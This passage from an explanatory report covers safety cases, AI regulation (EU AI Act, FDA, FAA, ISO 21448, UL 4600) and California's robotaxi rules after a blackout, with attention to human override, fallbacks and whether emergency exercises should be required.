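| Timed work without the model | No | No, because managers make the decision | Pace, accuracy and manual skill over a whole shift | An outage that starts without warning |
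| Staged release | Response to real pages | Dismissed pages and switch-offs | Only if the stopping rule or an outage triggers it | The load of a full release |

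## What do regulators require, and how do results enter the decision to deploy?

After its drills and trials, the hospital has a list of problems and has to decide whether to deploy the model. It can fix a problem, restrict how staff use the model, or accept the remaining risk.

The IT department fixes the oxygen alarm that nobody read at night by sending it to the night manager's pager. The hospital cannot retrain the supplier's model to make up for the lack of children in its training data, so it restricts the model's use and has ward staff score every child by hand. The third problem is that, by the earlier estimate, about ten true pages a year will get no response within an hour. More night staff would lower that number but not to zero, so somebody has to accept the remaining missed responses.

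The hospital should name that person, who needs the power to stop the model, so it could be the medical director but not a project manager whose job is to launch the system. A useful record of the decision gives the estimate, the assumption behind it, an expiry date and a result that would reopen the decision. The estimate of ten a year assumes that the nurse and the doctor fail independently, and it rises to about 41 if failures cluster on busy nights. The director might accept the risk for six months but reopen the decision if six or more pages go unanswered in a quarter. That would happen in about 4 percent of quarters if the true rate is ten a year, and in about 94 percent if it is 41. The director also needs to compare the model with the alternative, paper charts every four hours, which miss patients too.

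### The safety case

A safety case brings these decisions together in one document. The British Ministry of Defence's safety management standard describes it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

The hospital's main claim might be that ward patients are at least as safe with the model as without it. That depends on narrower claims: staff notice when the model fails, someone on every shift can and will switch it off, and staff can score patients reliably by hand until morning. Each claim needs its own evidence, recorded with the model version and staffing level at the time.

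A tabletop exercise mainly tests the claim that someone on every shift can switch off the model. The players' confusion about who had authority was enough to refute that claim, but a smooth discussion would only have left it plausible. To support the claims that staff would notice a failure, act on it and keep up scoring by hand, the hospital needs sessions with hidden faults and a timed shift without the model.

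Safety cases can go badly wrong when their writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft with no AI, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork. A hospital that has already announced a launch date for an AI system is under similar pressure to assume the system is safe.

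### Binding rules and voluntary standards

Most of the main rules and standards call for a failure analysis, but few require rehearsing an override or testing a fallback with the people who would have to carry it out.

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and safety components of critical infrastructure, Article 9 requires the provider to analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", test the system before release and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge "disregard, override or reverse" the output and bring the system to a safe halt, but the provider need not show that a tired nurse, for example, would use these controls in time. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but leaves fallbacks optional, since it says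 the measures providers may use "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which the technician in the tabletop exercise did not have. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft come under their own EU laws, so most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to them directly.

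In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its quality-system rule, revised in February 2026, requires manufacturers to document how they manage risk. Its nonbinding guidance on human factors advises them to watch representative users carry out critical tasks in simulated use, with at least 15 people from each user group. If overriding the device is a critical task, this amounts to a rehearsed override. Even if all 15 people succeed, the true failure rate could still be 18 percent. The FDA also lets a manufacturer agree on future updates in advance, with a plan for testing each one. This partly addresses the problem that a test result applies only to the version tested. The FDA does not check whether a particular hospital can work without the device.

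Aviation has the strictest of these failure analyses. The FAA's rule on airliner systems requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as about one in a billion flight hours, and says that no single failure may cause one. The standard did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes because Boeing had classified the hazard as less serious, based on its assumption about pilots. Only after the crashes did the FAA require software changes and new simulator training for pilots before the aircraft could return to service.

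ISO 21448 (2022) and UL 4600 (first published in 2020) are standards for cars that are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, including foreseeable misuse by drivers, and then test to reduce the number of unidentified dangerous situations. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, including its upkeep and the people who interact with it. It does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark, so a company could use stress tests as evidence or support its safety case another way.

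CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The nonbinding guidance advises plant operators to keep people involved in important decisions, to build in ways for the AI to fail without disrupting the process, and to cover AI failures in their incident response plans.

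| Rule or standard | Force | Failure analysis | Rehearsed override | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Not required, but the control must exist | Not required, and backup plans are optional |
| FDA | Quality rule binding, guidance not | Required | Recommended if it is a critical task | Not for the hospital's work without the device |
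| FAA airliner rule | Binding | Required | Mainly through pilot training | Required for the aircraft's own backups |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Yes, including hazards without a failure | Studies misuse, with no set drill | Through tests of the vehicle, not of support staff |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Yes, within a safety case | Company chooses its evidence | Company chooses its evidence |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Advised | Human oversight advised | Safe failure and response plans advised |

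### California after the blackout

Two state agencies share the decision to deploy robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The regulations do not define this term, as Inside Global Tech points out, so the department's officials decide how much risk to accept.

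California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, four months after the San Francisco blackout. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies must now prepare a "structured safety case" covering hardware, software and operations. They must also test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply for commercial deployment. This mileage is weak evidence of safety, because a company that drives 50,000 miles without a serious crash could still have a rate as high as 60 per million miles, more than 250 times the human benchmark that Waymo uses in Atlanta. Companies therefore have to provide the rest of the evidence in the safety case. The rules also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, area, speed or weather conditions, so it can impose a restriction instead of choosing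 between full approval and a ban.

According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), California has required since 1 July 2026 that a human operator answer each manufacturer's emergency phone line within 30 seconds. Every driverless car must have a two-way voice device so that a firefighter beside it can talk to the manufacturer. When emergency officials send an electronic order to clear an area, the manufacturer must direct its cars out within two minutes.

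Each of these targets sets a task and a time limit, so an exercise could test it. The DMV's announcement lists training, as well as response plans that companies must update every year, but it mentions no exercise. An official could check the phone line by calling it, but a call on a quiet night would reveal little about how the line would perform in a blackout. A few people with no other duties could probably have answered all of the city's 31 calls on 20 December promptly. Moving the cars is harder, because an operator may answer in ten seconds but have nobody free to send, and a car stuck in a jam cannot leave the area in two minutes whatever the company tells it to do.

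In its filing of 13 February 2026, San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) had urged the state to go further by requiring companies to have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to test them with public agencies "in tabletop exercises and, where requested, applied on-road exercises". Companies would also have to update the plans as their fleets or service areas grew, and tell local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages. Besides power cuts, the city was concerned that stalled cars could block an evacuation route after a large earthquake, with gas fires burning and some roads destroyed.

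The state has not adopted the city's proposal. Waymo applied in January to extend its service, and the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System objected, citing the blackout as an example of how stalled cars could disrupt its buses and trolleys. In May, the CPUC's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, operational measures and messages to riders, and the staff approved the expansion on 14 August. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) calls the answer "responsive" and sets no condition about exercises. The staff could decide only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements, and they referred wider policy questions to an open rulemaking. The approval covered 18 counties and allowed Waymo to more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according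 to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). Waymo said it would expand gradually.

Waymo states in its January application, *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), that a resilience team assesses the company's readiness "through exercises and real events", and that it is exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers. The letter's summary gives no results, so a regulator cannot learn from it whether anyone has tested the remote assistance staff with hundreds of requests at once.

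The open rulemaking has not taken up the proposal so far either, although the city had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision of 4 September, instead dealt with exemptions, the reinstatement of permits, disclosure of operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. The only first-stage issue it deferred was the transport of unaccompanied minors. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that the commission unanimously adopted a final version on 3 December. The commission could still require exercises at a later stage.

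The legislature has gone further on resources. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2028. If a whole fleet fails, the company must immediately tell local authorities the location and condition of its cars, and send technicians to any it cannot recover remotely. Cities can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks emergency work for more than 30 minutes, though a patient in an ambulance may have much less time than that.

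According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), a summary of the bill, the law also requires "communications capacity sufficient to support the maximum number of concurrent remote assistance" sessions. The effect of this requirement depends largely on how the DMV interprets it. In the invented blackout queue, a company could have a perfect connection for all 70 assistants and still have 409 cars waiting because it has too few assistants. The summary mentions training for police but no exercise that would show whether a company has enough assistants as well as enough bandwidth.

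An earlier version of the bill would have required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles and a technician at any incident within 10 minutes. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected to both provisions in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. For Waymo's fleet of 3,000 in early 2026, the ratio would have meant 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. On the invented ordinary day, only 25 of them would be busy at a time. The think tank had a point that such a ratio doesn't account for how often cars need help. The final law leaves technicians' response times to DMV guidelines, and the summary lists no staffing ratio.

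### Should exercises be mandatory and public?

One argument for a mandate is that voluntary cooperation may fade once companies have their permits. The city reports that companies work with local agencies most readily while a permit decision is pending. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-authors argued that regulators should require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. In their view, officials "shouldn't wait until an emergency arises" to check whether companies can meet their obligations (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). They would apply the same requirement to companies that provide automated driving for private cars.

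Other fields commonly require emergency exercises. US hospitals that take Medicare patients must exercise their emergency plans twice a year, and the FAA requires larger airports to hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least once every three years. Like robotaxi fleets, these hospitals and airports have to keep working with outside responders in a serious emergency, though neither rule concerns AI.

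Regulators could instead judge companies by their record. SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service. A company would advance only if it met standards for collisions, obstruction of first responders, vehicle retrievals and unplanned stops, and it could drop back a stage if it did badly. Real events are better evidence than a discussion, but a fleet can have an excellent record until its first large blackout, and a small fleet in an early stage would hardly strain its remote staff. The framework and the exercises would therefore complement each other.

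Confidentiality is the operators' best-documented concern. In the rulemaking, Tesla argued that even the conditions in which its cars can operate contain trade secrets. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its detailed stoppage reports. The transportation authority complained in 2025 that companies had heavily redacted their reports to the CPUC, and that the commission had listed some of their confidentiality claims as "under review" for more than three years. Secrecy is hard to justify for the time and place of a stop on a public street, which any passer-by can see. Operators have a stronger case for withholding the details of an exercise, because a list of what overwhelms a fleet could help a saboteur. Publication could also discourage players from admitting mistakes.

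Raw numbers can mislead too, as when journalists reported 1,593 stops as 1,593 stalled cars. Waymo told the commission that evaluating stoppages takes expert manual review. The city proposed reviewing the data jointly, which would also help exercise planners spot problems such as a depot close to a fire station. The commission's December decision suggests a compromise is possible, since it required companies to publish basic facts about where and when their cars operate but not the technical detail behind them. From 2028, Senate Bill 1246 will require quarterly reports on immobilised cars and fleetwide failures, though the public will see only summary statistics for each company.

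The cost depends on the kind of exercise. A four-hour discussion among twenty people takes 80 hours of staff time, plus planning, which is little for a company with thousands of cars. An on-road exercise with hundreds of cars would be expensive and could cause the kind of traffic jam it was meant to study. The city wants the requirements to increase with fleet size, which would spare small companies most of the cost.

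Box-ticking is the most serious worry, because a badly written mandate would produce exercises that nobody can fail. The Nimrod safety case met a formal requirement but missed the danger. A rule that only counts exercises could lead to the same result, since a company could comply by discussing a minor problem, such as a flat tyre, twice a year. There is also little evidence that emergency exercises improve later performance, so the main reason to require them is that they can reveal gaps.

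A regulator could guard against easy exercises by choosing the scenario and the pass mark itself. For example, it could specify that half the fleet requests help within ten minutes and that no car may wait more than a minute for an answer. The company could run the test without moving any cars by sending recorded requests to its assistants' training screens. It would then publish the longest wait, the fixes and their deadlines, without revealing anything about its software. This test would not show whether tow crews could reach the cars through blocked streets, so the city would also need an on-road exercise, perhaps with a dozen cars at night.
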